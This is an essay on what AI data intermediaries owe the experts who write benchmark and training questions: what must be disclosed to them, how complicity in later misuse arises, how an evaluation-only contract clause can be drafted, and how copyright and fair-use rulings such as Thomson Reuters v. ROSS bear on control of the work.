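An expert who writes questions for an AI company usually isn't a human subject, so no ethics board decides what the company must tell her. The company can still wrong her by withholding information. Suppose a third-party recruiter invites a virologist to write 20 questions for a test of whether chatbots could help someone make a dangerous virus. She accepts because that danger worries her. The recruiter knows, but doesn't mention, that the developer paying for the test may also use her questions to train a better assistant for laboratory work. She would have refused if she had known.

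### Does payment settle the matter?

The simplest answer is that an expert who writes questions for an AI developer has no complaint about how they are used, because the developer paid her. A competent adult can sell her work on any terms she accepts. The fee compensates her for giving up control of the questions, and if she cares how they are used, she can ask, charge more or turn the job down. After the sale the questions belong to the developer, and she has no more right to know how they are used than a carpenter has to know who will sit in a chair he sold.

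People often agree to things without knowing exactly what or whom they are helping. *Informed Consent* (Millum and Bromwich, 2021) points out that someone can validly lend a car for an hour without knowing why the borrower needs it. Similarly, most employees never hear about most of their employer's customers.

But the carpenter can guess what people do with chairs, and an employee knows who employs her and can usually find out what the company sells. The virologist works through an intermediary that may hide the client's name and forbid her to discuss the project with colleagues who might recognise it. Payment also can't excuse a lie about what is for sale. *Lies, Control, and Consent* (Bromwich and Millum, 2018) notes that even in contract law, minor fraudulent misrepresentation can make an agreement void. The virologist's recruiter left something out rather than lying. People leave things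 out of every agreement, so the question is which omissions matter.

### Facts that would have changed her mind

*Rethinking informed consent in bioethics* (Manson and O'Neill, 2007) treats consent as a way to waive a duty that others owe you. For example, people have a duty not to cut each other open, and a patient who agrees to surgery waives that duty for one surgeon and one operation. How much a clinician has to explain depends on what the patient is waiving, so open-heart surgery requires more explanation than taking a pulse.

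The virologist also waives something when she agrees, because nobody may use her questions without her permission. The recruiter has little to explain if she permits a single test, but if she signs away every use forever, she gives up much more and should be told what that includes. *Consent as a compositional act*, which applies the same idea to research data, suggests looking for where a project departs from what people would normally expect. Training a model on questions written for a safety test is one such departure.

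Manson and O'Neill argue that consent can never be fully specific and that more specific consent isn't always ethically better, so they would not want the recruiter to list every conceivable use. However, their theory is hard to turn into an actual form. The review *Neil C. Manson and Onora O'Neill* (2008) criticizes their book for discussing almost no cases.

The philosopher Dougherty (2013), in *Sex, Lies, and Consent*, takes a stricter line. He argues that deceiving someone about a "deal breaker", a fact that would have made them refuse, invalidates their consent. His subject is sex, but he builds the argument from claims about rights in general:

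1. People have rights over their bodies and property, and to consent is to waive some of those rights.
2. They waive only the rights they intend to waive.
3. Their intentions have limits, many of which they never state.
4. If an act has a feature that would have made them refuse, it falls outside those limits, and they have not consented to it.

Consent is always to an act under some description, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains. Dougherty imagines that Aisha asks to leave her dog in his apartment. She knows he loathes Chihuahuas, so she tells him it is a Great Dane. When he comes home and finds a Chihuahua, Aisha can't defend herself by saying he agreed to a dog, because he agreed to a Great Dane. By Dougherty's argument, the virologist who agreed to write a test did not agree to write training data, even if the questions are identical.

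The argument is harder to defend when nobody knows about the deal breaker. In another of Dougherty's examples, Courtney lets Candace store some antique skis in her basement. Neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused if she had known. Dougherty accepts that Courtney has not validly consented, but excuses Candace because she couldn't have known. Bromwich and Millum object that if unknown deal breakers can invalidate consent, people would have to search for them before agreeing to anything important, and that Dougherty can't distinguish being wronged from having regrets. If the virologist learns in five years that the developer's founder supports a political party she despises, she may wish she had never taken the job, but that doesn't mean the recruiter mistreated her.

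Bromwich and Millum (2013) think withholding information is wrong because it controls someone's decision by choosing what she gets to consider. Their paper, *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation*, compares two drug trials. In both, the volunteer is told about two risks and that there may be others nobody has discovered. The first researcher has told her volunteer everything she knows, while the second knows about a further risk and doesn't mention it. The two volunteers have the same information, but only the second volunteer's consent is invalid.

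In their later paper, Millum and Bromwich turn this into a test. The person asking for consent must disclose a fact if and only if

- she knows it,
- she has reason to think it is relevant to the other person's decision, and
- she judges that the other person would reasonably expect to hear it.

By this test, the recruiter should have told the virologist about the training. He knew about it and had reason to think it mattered, because he was recruiting people who worry about what AI can do with viruses. Someone invited to write a safety test would also expect to hear that it doubles as training data. The recruiter resembles a woman in one of Bromwich and Millum's examples, who asks a man for fifty dollars for child refugees and plans to keep the money. She lies and the recruiter only keeps quiet, but both the man and the virologist make a decision that one more fact would have reversed.

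Good intentions don't justify withholding information that might matter to a contributor. In 1963, researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected live cancer cells into 22 chronically ill patients. They avoided the word "cancer" because they thought it would frighten the patients needlessly. Bromwich and Millum observe that this worry was itself evidence that the patients should have heard the word. Similarly, if an intermediary hides a client's identity because contributors might leave, that concern is evidence that they should be told who the client is.

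A confidentiality agreement doesn't always excuse withholding information either. Bromwich and Millum imagine a researcher who accepts money to keep a drug's risks secret, and openly tells volunteers that she has done so. They argue that she had no right to sign, because she already owed volunteers the information. By the same reasoning, Epoch should not have signed a contract that kept it from telling mathematicians about OpenAI's access to their problems. Writing a mathematics problem is much safer than taking an untested drug, though, so a client's reasons for secrecy can more easily outweigh a contributor's claim to know. Bromwich and Millum accept that other duties sometimes outweigh the duty to inform, but the person asking for consent must then say that she is holding something back. Handshake at least does this when it tells contributors that it can't name its clients.

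Philosophers also disagree about how serious these wrongs are. *Consent and Deception* (Jubb, 2017) argues against Dougherty that deception need not seriously undermine consent. Dougherty himself thinks consent matters much more for bodies than for property, and that the law might reasonably protect people who relied in good faith on a flawed agreement about property. The virologist's case is less serious than that of the patients in Brooklyn. But the recruiter could have avoided wronging her with one sentence, and should have done so even if the wrong was minor.

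### Responsibility for what others do with the work

An expert may also need information because she could share the blame for what others do with her work. *On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017) defines complicity as contributing to someone else's wrongdoing. How complicit someone is depends partly on how close the contribution is to the wrong and how easily the contributor could reverse it. *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* (Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to doctors in fertility clinics that push unproven treatments. Doctors are complicit if they contribute voluntarily and they know, or are to blame for not knowing, both that they are contributing and that something is wrong. They don't have to share the clinic's aims to be complicit.

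This gives an argument for disclosure:

1. People should not contribute to serious wrongs without a good reason.
2. Work done for AI can contribute to serious wrongs, for example if a government uses the model to track down dissidents.
3. A contributor can't judge how likely this is, or whether the good outweighs it, unless she knows who will get her work and why.
4. Someone who asks for her help should therefore tell her what he knows about this.

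The argument implies that a contributor who is blamelessly unaware of a wrong isn't complicit in it, so, oddly, a recruiter's silence could keep her conscience clear. That doesn't justify the silence, because people who object to surveillance want to avoid helping with it, and having an excuse afterwards does little to make up for having helped. Ignorance also becomes a weaker excuse over time, since an expert who has read that intermediaries work for armies, and who never asks, may be to blame for not knowing.

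An expert needs to know how her data will be used before she signs, because confidentiality rules may stop her from speaking out afterwards. *Making sense of it all* suggests that the scientists He Jiankui confided in before he created the first genome-edited babies were partly responsible because they stayed silent. A contributor who discovers a wrongful use after promising to keep the project secret faces a similar choice between breaking her word and saying nothing.

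Suppose the developer's assistant, improved by the virologist's questions, helps someone make a dangerous virus. Her 20 questions were a tiny part of the training and far removed from the crime, but nobody can remove them from the model. If she had known about the training, she would have what Lepora and Goodin call "a case to answer", meaning that she would have to justify her choice, and she might be able to. A review of their book, *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, gives the example of Oskar Schindler, who contributed to the Nazi war effort while protecting more than a thousand Jews from the Holocaust. A virologist could decide to help a developer she distrusts because the test might prevent something worse, but only if she knows about the training.

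The recruiter might reply that another virologist would have written the questions anyway. *An ethical defense of safer supply* describes an analysis by the philosopher Gregory Mellema that would reject this excuse. Someone who sells a gun to a murderer is complicit even if the murderer could have bought one elsewhere. The virologist's refusal is less effective if someone else replaces her, which may matter to her if refusing means giving up a good fee. She still needs to know the facts to decide whether refusing is worth it.

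This argument applies only to uses that are actually wrong. An expert may have good reasons not to want to train her own replacement, but a company that builds a competing product isn't necessarily doing anything wrong. The expert has to rely on the argument from consent, or on what the recruiter promised her.

### A stated purpose as a promise

So far the recruiter has known about the training and kept quiet. Suppose instead that the developer honestly plans only to test its models, and the recruiter says so in his invitation. Nobody has hidden anything, but eight months later the developer changes its mind and trains on the questions. Bromwich and Millum hold that whether someone controlled a decision depends on what happened up to the moment of consent, so they can't say that the virologist's consent was invalid.

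The expert can still say that the intermediary gave its word. It told her the purpose to persuade her to contribute, and she relied on that statement when she spent two weeks on the questions and perhaps accepted a lower fee than she would have asked for training data. Anyone who obtains work by stating a purpose should either keep to it or ask the expert to release them from it.

The intermediary might answer that it was describing a plan and never promised anything. Dougherty's view that people promise only what they take themselves to be promising gives this answer some support. But he adds that the other person may have a separate complaint about "a legitimate, but unfulfilled, expectation". The strength of that complaint depends on how specific the invitation was. "We will use your questions only for testing" is a promise, whatever the recruiter later says he meant, but "Help us make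 AI safer" is too vague to rule out training. An intermediary that wants to be free to change its plans can say so in writing, so that the virologist knows what risk she is taking.

A promise binds only whoever makes it. If only the intermediary promised that the questions wouldn't be used for training, the developer breaks no promise by training on them. So the intermediary shouldn't give assurances about the developer's conduct unless the developer has given it the same assurances.

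### Important to whom?

All these arguments depend on some way to decide which facts are important enough to mention. Doctors have sometimes used a professional standard, which Encyclopedia.com's *Informed Consent* describes as telling patients as much as other professionals generally do. This would be a bad rule for AI data, because most intermediaries say little and any of them could meet the standard by doing the same.

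A better test is what contributors find important, but this could mean either what a reasonable contributor would want to know or what the recruiter knows this particular contributor cares about. The two usually call for the same disclosures. For example, most people would want to know that they are working for an army.

But suppose the virologist mentions in her interview that she left her last laboratory because of its animal experiments, and the client wants to use her questions to test an assistant that plans experiments on mice. Virologists have used animals for so long that most wouldn't think the mice worth mentioning. The recruiter can keep quiet about them if he only has to tell her what a reasonable virologist would find important, but not if he has to tell her what he knows she finds important.

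Bromwich and Millum combine the two standards. A researcher should disclose the facts that people often find relevant, along with any others she has reason to think matter to this person. This works better than either standard alone, because a recruiter who had to consider only reasonable contributors could take advantage of what he knew about the virologist. If he had to consider only a contributor's stated concerns, he could say nothing to someone who was shy or didn't know that developers can train on test questions.

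A contributor may also care less than most. If the virologist says she doesn't mind who is paying, the recruiter should still tell her in writing, but she needn't read it. Bromwich and Millum describe Gabriel, who has been in half a dozen medical trials and stops reading a consent form after a couple of paragraphs because he trusts the doctor. They think his consent may be valid, since the doctor gave him a fair opportunity to understand.

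A platform with five million experts can't get to know them all, but it can ask each one which uses or customers they would refuse to create data for. Millum and Bromwich similarly recommend that medical researchers first disclose what is generally relevant and then ask whether the person wants to know more. An intermediary may prefer not to ask experts about their objections or developers about their plans, because the answers would give it more to disclose. Bromwich and Millum treat a researcher who deliberately avoids learning a relevant fact much like one who hides it, and an intermediary that avoids questions so that it has less to disclose should be judged the same way.

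A developer doesn't have to answer every question an expert asks. Bromwich and Millum imagine a volunteer who has vowed never to support adulterers and wants to know whether the researchers have been faithful to their partners. The researchers' privacy outweighs his wish to know, and an expert has no better claim to know the politics or religion of a developer's staff.

### Informing contributors and obeying them

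A developer that has to tell contributors about a use doesn't therefore have to let them forbid it. If the recruiter tells the virologist the truth and she offers to write questions that may be used only for testing, the developer may turn her down. She has no right to a job on her own terms, just as the developer has no right to her questions. But if the developer accepts her condition, it is bound by that agreement.

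Brookings' *The case for consent in the AI data gold rush* (2025) argues that AI companies should need explicit permission to train on text from websites, because creators should have "ultimate authority over how their work is used". This is a reasonable demand for publishers whose text companies took without asking. A paid expert, however, can use her authority when she decides whether to sell her work and on what terms. She can also sell all of that authority, as long as she knows she is doing so. In Ajmani and colleagues' terms, disclosure makes her informed and lets her consent, but it doesn't give her agency over what happens later.

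The difference is clearest when a contributor's preference is bad. Suppose an expert would refuse to help if she knew that immigrants would use the model. Dougherty discusses people with racist preferences about sex, and says that in matters of consent, others must respect people's wills "as they actually are, not as they ought to be." An intermediary that took this view would not trick the expert into contributing, but it shouldn't accept her condition either. It can tell her who will use the model and let her leave.

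### Objections to disclosure and control

Nobody can foresee everything that people will do with a dataset in ten years, so the recruiter only has to tell the virologist what he knows and warn her that there may be uses nobody has thought of yet, as researchers do with unknown risks. But he shouldn't use that uncertainty as an excuse to be vague about what is already known, such as whether the developer is considering training on her questions.

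Conditions on use also make data less valuable. A developer that may use the data to test models but not to train them gets less for its money, and has to keep the questions out of its training data. If 20 virologists each set different conditions, it has 20 sets of rules to follow. These are good reasons to offer everyone the same terms or to pay less for restricted work, but not to hide the terms, which take almost no effort to write down. If experts ask for more money once they know the terms, the old price was low partly because they didn't know what they were selling.

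Suppose 100 virologists have written a test, and 99 of them want to share it with a public health agency. If everyone has to agree to a new use, one objector can stop it. Usually the intermediary can remove the objector's questions and share the rest, but this is harder with a rubric that the whole group wrote together. The group could agree at the start that two-thirds of them can approve a new use, so that anyone unwilling to be outvoted can decline to contribute.

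Virology tests need secrecy more than most tests, because leaked questions might show a would-be attacker which steps matter. That risk justifies hiding the questions from the public, but not hiding the funder's name or plans from the expert who wrote the questions.

The virologist should be most troubled by the objection that honesty with experts about how their work may be used could lead to deaths. If she and her colleagues refuse to write the test because the developer may train on it, people may not notice in time that a model can help make a biological weapon. If physicians refuse to write medical questions, a chatbot may go on giving dangerous advice about chest pain.

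The developer can often solve this problem by promising not to train on the questions, or by letting an independent organisation keep them. If it insists on training and the virologists refuse to contribute, its own terms are the reason the test is missing. Refusals may also be rarer than recruiters fear. Concerns about data sharing kept hardly anyone out of the genome studies that McGuire and colleagues examined, though virologists may respond differently from those volunteers. Experts who discover that they were deceived may also refuse to help with the next test, when the models are more dangerous.

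An emergency could still leave a developer with three days to check a model and only one virologist who can do it. Other reasons can outweigh the duty to disclose that Bromwich and Millum describe, and preventing a catastrophe is as strong a reason as any. Even then, the recruiter should tell the virologist that he is withholding something and let her decide whether to trust him.

### A one-page disclosure for a virologist

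Suppose the developer agrees not to train on the questions, and the intermediary writes the virologist an honest description of the project. In the table below, "we" means the intermediary, and a real description would name Company A. An item is marked as required if the arguments support telling her about it. The arguments don't show that she is entitled to favourable terms.

| Item | What the virologist reads | Who could enforce it | Required or desirable |
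|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | Company A, which sells chatbots, is paying for this test. | You, against us, if this is false | Required: the kind of funder, and its name unless there is a good reason for secrecy |
| Recipients | We and Company A will have your questions and answers. Nobody else will. | You, against us; we, against Company A | Required: which organisations. Desirable: which teams |
| Permitted uses | Company A may score its models on your questions and use the scores to choose between versions. This could make its models better at virology. It has promised us in writing not to train on the questions. Its customers include drug companies and armed forces. | We, against Company A, though we can't inspect its training data | Required |
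| Resale | Neither we nor Company A may sell or license your questions. | You, against us; we, against Company A | Required: whether anyone may resell them. Desirable: the names of buyers |
| Publication | We will publish the models' scores but not your questions. | You, against us | Required: whether the questions will become public. Desirable: a chance to read the report first |
| Duration | These limits last for five years. Company A must then delete its copies. | We, against Company A, by demanding written confirmation | Required: when the limits end. Desirable: deletion |
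| Withdrawal | You may withdraw any question until 1 March, when we deliver the test. After that, we can only leave it out of new versions. | You, against us | Required: whether and until when she can withdraw. Desirable: the right to withdraw |
| Enforcement | Only we can act against Company A. If we learn that it has broken a promise, we will tell you within 30 days. | You, against us, if we fail to tell you | Required: who can enforce each promise. Desirable: news of a breach, and checks by an outsider |

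An expert deserves to know first who is funding the work, because people who agree to help usually expect to know who is paying. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's ethical principles for medical research, requires researchers to tell participants the sources of funding. It doesn't bind an intermediary, but it shows that the expectation is normal.

The line about customers matters to experts who worry about complicity. The line about better models is there because a virologist who reads only that Company A won't train on her questions may assume that those questions can't help it improve its models. The page also has to state when the limits end, because a promise that expires without notice is misleading. It has to state who can enforce them too, because "Company A has promised" sounds much more reassuring to an expert who thinks she can sue Company A herself.

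The wording matters too. Bromwich and Millum describe a patient with Parkinson's disease who can't tell whether a study is safe, because the doctor talks about "blockade of transmission of certain electrical impulses in the heart". The virologist would understand that phrase, but she may never have heard of a reward model or a held-out set. The intermediary should explain in a sentence what training is and let her ask questions before she signs.

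At the bottom of the page, the recruiter should ask the expert whether there is any use or customer she would refuse to create data for. If she writes "animal experiments", the recruiter should find out whether Company A's assistant will plan any, and tell her before she starts work.

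## Can a contract or licence limit how the data is used?

According to the virologist's page, Company A has promised in writing not to train on her questions. That promise is useful only if someone has both the legal right and a reason to enforce it. Whether she has that right depends on what she signed and on the agreement between the intermediary and Company A. US law matters most because most of the large intermediaries and developers are American.

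### Who owns an expert's work

Under US copyright law, an expert owns the copyright in a question as soon as she writes it down, unless the question is a "work made for hire", in which case the law treats her employer or client as the author. Anything an employee writes as part of her job is a work made for hire. A contractor's work counts as one only if the client ordered it for one of nine uses listed in the Copyright Act and both sides sign a document calling it a work made for hire. The contractor rule applies to experts at Mercor, which engages everyone on its platform as an independent contractor.

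Two of the nine uses are "as a test" and "as answer material for a test". Congress wrote this list in 1976 with human examinees in mind, and no court seems to have decided whether questions for a machine count. A benchmark fits the ordinary meaning of the words well, and a rubric or model solution would be the answer material. Another of the nine uses is in a collective work, such as an anthology, and an intermediary could argue that a benchmark by 60 mathematicians is one. Training data fits the list less well. An example conversation isn't a test, and it is an "instructional text" only if a model counts as a pupil. The law looks at the use for which the client ordered the work, so a developer that commissioned a test would not lose the copyright by training on it later.

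Most clients don't depend on the list, because their contracts tend to say both that the work is "made for hire" and that the contractor assigns the copyright to the client. *Work Made for Hire … or Not* (Mitchell, 2020) explains that if the work doesn't qualify as made for hire, the contractor owns the copyright, but the assignment transfers it to the client. The legal publisher Thomson Reuters offers companies a standard contractor agreement with both provisions. Assignment is slightly worse for the client, because an author can take back a copyright 35 years after assigning it. That right may be worth a lot to a songwriter, but it may matter little to someone who writes benchmark questions, which can be obsolete in two years.

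Under Anthropic's *Inbound Services Agreement*, its general terms for contractors, the contractor "assigns all right, title, and interest in the Developed IP", and if the law prevents the transfer, Anthropic gets a licence instead. An expert who signs a clause like this keeps no copyright in the work. The developer can then use the work in any way it hasn't promised not to, as OpenAI can with the FrontierMath problems it owns.

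Mercor's terms of service for workers don't mention ownership, which the agreements for individual projects presumably cover. The terms let Mercor change them at any time without prior notice, and anyone who keeps using the platform accepts the changes. A restriction on how data is used would therefore have little value in terms like these, and would be better in a signed agreement that only another signed document can change.

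Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 3,000 very hard questions on many subjects, started from a better position. The Center for AI Safety's *Competition Terms* required each entrant to confirm that she "owns any copyright applicable to the entry" and had no conflicting obligations to an employer. A hospital, for example, may own a question that a physician wrote as part of her job, in which case she can't restrict its use. The terms don't transfer the copyright or limit what the organisers can do with a question, and they refer to separate Terms and Conditions.

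Scale AI's invitation, *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* (2024), told experts that the benchmark would measure how close AI was to expert level. It also said that the benchmark would be public apart from a small private set, so experts who wanted to keep their questions out of training data had fair warning not to submit them. It offered co-authorship of the paper, and prizes of $5,000 for the top 50 questions and $500 for the next 500.

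When the organisers later paid people to report errors in the benchmark, they set stricter terms. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety declared all reports their property and, in the same paragraph, took a non-exclusive licence to use them. An owner doesn't need a licence, but a transfer of copyright requires a signed document. The licence may be there in case the transfer fails.

If an expert and her client have no signed agreement about ownership, she normally keeps the copyright and the client gets an implied licence to use the work for the purpose they both had in mind. An expert without a written contract may therefore have more control over her work than one who signed a standard contract.

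### Which promises bind the developer

Suppose the virologist assigns the copyright in her questions to the intermediary, which promises her in writing that the questions will be used only for evaluation. The intermediary delivers them to Company A but forgets to mention the restriction, and Company A trains on them. The virologist can sue the intermediary for breaking its promise, but Company A promised her nothing and had permission from the new copyright owner.

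She might still have a claim under US law for tortious interference with contract if Company A knew about the promise and induced the intermediary to break it. Thomson Reuters made this claim against ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that wanted to train a legal search engine. According to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*, Thomson Reuters had refused to license its Westlaw research service to ROSS, which got around the refusal by hiring another company, LegalEase. The virologist would have to prove what Company A knew, which is hard to do from outside the company.

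If the intermediary's contract with Company A includes the restriction, Company A has to obey it. The intermediary can sue if Company A doesn't, but it may not want to. Mercor, for example, gets about nine-tenths of its revenue from companies that build AI models, and few businesses would sue such a customer over 20 virology questions.

Company A might also pass the questions to Company B, such as a contractor that runs its tests. Company B is free to train on them unless it has promised Company A not to. Every contract in the chain therefore has to include the restriction and require the recipient to put the same terms in any further contract.

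The virologist would be safest if she could enforce the contract between the intermediary and Company A herself. Normally only the people who signed a contract can enforce it, with an exception for someone they intended to benefit. For example, a widow can sue her husband's life insurer even though only he signed the policy. But a café owner who expected customers from a new office block can't sue when the builder abandons the project, because the people who signed the building contract didn't intend it to benefit the café.

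To enforce a contract in California, a third party has to show that she would benefit from it, that benefiting her was a motivating purpose of the parties, and that letting her sue fits the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations. Company A would argue that its purpose was to get a virology test, not to benefit virologists.

A lawsuit about televisions shows how long a licence dispute can take to settle. In 2018 the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit, bought a Vizio smart TV containing software under the GNU General Public License (GPL), which lets companies use programmers' code in their products if they share the source code on request. The nonprofit asked for the code, considered Vizio's responses inadequate, and sued in 2021. It had not written the software but sued as a customer entitled to benefit from the licence, and its *Current Status of Vizio Case*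 stresses that the nonprofit wants no money. Many contributors would be in a similar position, since they want a developer to stop doing something and have no loss that is easy to price.

Vizio first tried to move the case to federal court, arguing that the GPL is only a copyright licence, not a contract. LWN's *SFC v. Vizio remanded back to California state courts* reports that the federal judge disagreed and returned the case to state court. In December 2023 the state court held that copyright law did not displace the contract claim and refused to dismiss the argument about intended beneficiaries, according to DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024).

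A later tentative ruling favoured the nonprofit for a different reason. Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* explains that the judge was inclined to find that a direct contract was formed when the nonprofit's systems administrator asked for the source code. He was inclined to reject the beneficiary argument, mainly on procedural grounds. In February 2026, however, he ruled that both arguments had to go to trial, scheduled for August. Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* notes that the beneficiary argument depends partly on disputed evidence about the licence's intent and scope. The parties also disagree about who asked for the code and when, which matters for the direct contract argument.

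That was more than four years after the nonprofit sued. The virologist can avoid most of this with one sentence in the contract that names contributors as intended beneficiaries. Her lawyer should also look for the standard term that only the parties have rights under the contract, and add an exception for contributors.

Company A could instead make its promise directly to the experts, in a letter each signs before starting. The direct-contract argument against Vizio relies on a menu in its TVs that offered the source code to anyone who asked, and Baker Botts warns companies that public offers can create obligations of their own. A virologist who writes questions in response to such a letter has a stronger case than someone who read on a forum that a developer doesn't train on its tests.

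### An evaluation-only clause

"Evaluation only" is too vague for a contract because, like the phrase "for evaluations" that Epoch used for FrontierMath, it doesn't rule out tuning. The intermediary could instead put this clause in its contract with Company A:

1. Company A may use the Materials only to measure the performance of a model version that it has finished developing, and to report the result.
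2. Company A may not use the Materials, or any score or output it obtains with them, to change a model's parameters (including as a reward or penalty), to choose between versions of a model or methods of training, or to write or select training data.
3. The Materials include the questions, answers, rubrics and verifiers, and any translation, paraphrase, variation or artificial example based on them.
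4. Company A may pass the Materials to another organisation only if that organisation first agrees in writing to this whole clause.
5. Company A has permission to copy the Materials only for the use in paragraph 1, and only while it complies with paragraphs 2 to 4.
6. Each contributor is an intended beneficiary of this clause and may enforce it against Company A. Nothing elsewhere in this contract limits that right.

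A developer can accept the first paragraph, at least for one model. According to Nat McAleese, OpenAI looked at o3's FrontierMath results only after choosing which version to announce. But when Company A's engineers plan their next model, they will remember that the last one scored poorly on virology, and no contract can make them forget it. An expert who doesn't want the score to influence the next model has to keep it from them too.

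The third paragraph covers copies that share no sentence with the original. The university team that trained its chatbot on artificial versions of its experts' conversations would have broken it. It doesn't cover tasks that other experts write independently in the same style, though Mercor's own results suggest that such tasks can raise a model's score a great deal. The intermediary could also ban any data made to improve performance on the test. But Company A may be buying thousands of virology tasks for its laboratory assistant and would find it hard to show that none were aimed at this test, so it would probably refuse the ban or pay much less.

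Company A will also worry about breaking the clause by accident, for example if someone posts the questions online and its crawler picks them up. A fair compromise is to require the company to take reasonable steps to filter out the questions and to tell the intermediary if it finds it has trained on them.

An evaluation-only clause makes no sense for projects that also need the data for training. Mercor's job advertisement *IP Law Expert* offers lawyers a one-time payment of $1,800 to $2,100 to help build simulated workplaces that AI agents are "trained and evaluated in". Lawyers who don't want their work used for training could only decline that project, even if they could draft a good evaluation-only clause.

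### What copyright adds

A contract binds only those who agree to it, while copyright binds everyone. Suppose the virologist keeps her copyright and licenses the questions only for evaluation. The intermediary then can't give Company A the right to use them for anything else. If the questions leak to Company C, which never signed anything, she can still sue Company C for copying them.

Even when someone has signed a licence, the consequences of breaking a limit depend on whether it is a condition of the licence or only a promise. A licensee that breaks a condition no longer has permission to copy, so its copies can infringe the copyright. If it breaks only a promise, it has breached a contract but still has permission. In Jacobsen v. Katzer (2008), a dispute about software for model railways, a US appeals court treated the attribution requirement in an open licence as a condition. In MDY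 v. Blizzard (2010), another appeals court held that players who used a bot in World of Warcraft had only broken a promise, because the rule against bots had nothing to do with Blizzard's rights as a copyright owner, such as the right to control copying.

Paragraph 5 of the clause turns its limits into conditions as far as the law allows. That should work for training, because Company A has to copy the questions into its training data. It probably won't work for tuning, because Company A may already have permission to run the test, and picking the version with the best score uses only a number, which nobody owns. A ban on tuning therefore needs a contract.

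Copyright also protects only the way someone expresses an idea. It doesn't protect an answer such as "17", or the fact that a certain mutation makes a virus spread faster. Where there are only a few ways to state an idea, US courts say the expression has "merged" with it and protect neither. Many mathematics problems are close to this, since there aren't many ways to ask for the number of rational points on a particular curve. A made-up patient case with a history, misleading symptoms and 18 marking criteria is much more likely to be protected.

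The case against ROSS gives some idea of how little originality copyright requires. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which summarize the legal points in a court's opinion. They generally follow the court's own language and keep each headnote to 800 characters where possible. The trial judge still found a "creative spark" in choosing which words matter and "chiseling away the surrounding mass" (Ballard Spahr, 2025). An expert who writes a rubric makes similar choices about what a good answer must contain.

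In September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit agreed that the headnotes were original, but it did not decide whether a headnote that copies a court's opinion word for word is original. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court got the merger doctrine wrong. If other courts share Authors Alliance's view, short statements of law, medicine or mathematics will be the first to lose protection.

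### The fair-use rulings

A developer that copies protected work without permission can still win a copyright case if the copying is fair use. US courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, how much of it was taken, and the effect on its market. A "transformative" use, one that serves a new purpose, helps the developer on the first factor.

Two federal judges in California ruled on books and generative AI in June 2025. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup found that training Claude models on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. He also warned that training on copyrighted books without permission would often be illegal, since a model could flood the market with competing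 works.

ROSS lost its appeal, which Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) describes as the first about AI training to reach a US appeals court. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

The copying took place while ROSS was buying a common kind of expert data. LegalEase and a subcontractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, which they graded as great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers took thousands of their questions from Westlaw headnotes because it was easy, and the "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. ROSS used the memos to train its search engine to match questions with passages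 that answer them. The trial judge found that the writers had copied 2,243 headnotes so clearly that no reasonable juror could disagree.

*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains the court's reasoning. ROSS argued that it used headnotes only in training, so its users never saw them. The court looked at the training's purpose and found that both companies used headnotes to help people find relevant law, which made ROSS's use "minimally transformative, at best". ROSS could have written its questions from ten million free court opinions, and the court held that "ease is not a justification for copying". The fact that headnotes are published and largely factual counted slightly in ROSS's favour, but the fact that it had taken only 0.08 percent of them did not help it. ROSS had also set out to replace Westlaw in its own market.

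Expert-written AI data may have stronger legal protection against unlicensed copying than novels do. The trial judge in the ROSS case counted "data to train legal AIs" as a market that copying could harm (Sookman, 2025). A novelist has to show that a market for their work as training data exists or is likely to develop, but intermediaries already sell rubrics and test questions to developers for hundreds of dollars each. A developer that takes one without paying therefore deprives someone of a sale, and uses the work for much the same purpose as a paying customer would. If the expert wrote a question to measure models, the developer could argue that using it to train them is a new purpose, but after ROSS a court might ask whether both uses serve to build better AI.

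A contributor's fear of being replaced is unlikely to count in a fair use analysis, which covers harm to the market for the chest-pain case the physician wrote, not harm to the market for physicians.

Lawyers disagree about how far the ROSS ruling reaches. Madigan (2026), writing for a group that represents copyright owners, says its fair use analysis should worry generative AI defendants. But the court emphasized that ROSS's system only returned passages from existing opinions and wrote nothing new. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, copyright lawyers still expect parties to test the reasoning in pending AI cases almost immediately. The ruling binds federal trial courts only in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, while most of the developers are in California.

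These rulings benefit the copyright owner, who is seldom the expert. If the virologist has assigned the copyright in her questions to the intermediary, only the intermediary can sue Company C for infringement. If a developer owns the copyright, it can use the questions without infringing.

On appeal, ROSS didn't dispute that it was responsible for what LegalEase and the subcontractor had copied. A developer in that position will want each expert to guarantee that her work is original, as Humanity's Last Exam asked its contributors to do.

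Fair use is a defence to copyright infringement, so it doesn't normally excuse a developer that breaks a signed promise not to train. But copyright law can block a contract claim if the promise only forbids copying. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York rejected a claim on that ground. Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics it doesn't own, had claimed that Google broke the site's terms of service by copying the lyrics. A virologist who has assigned her copyright might face the same objection. She would be safer with promises that cover more than copying, such as Company A's promises to delete the questions after five years and not to use the scores for tuning.

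### Public licences

The makers of a public benchmark can't negotiate with everyone who downloads it, so they publish a licence with it. Most of the usual open licences allow any use, including training and military use, if the user gives credit. Mercor's published medical cases have a licence of this kind.

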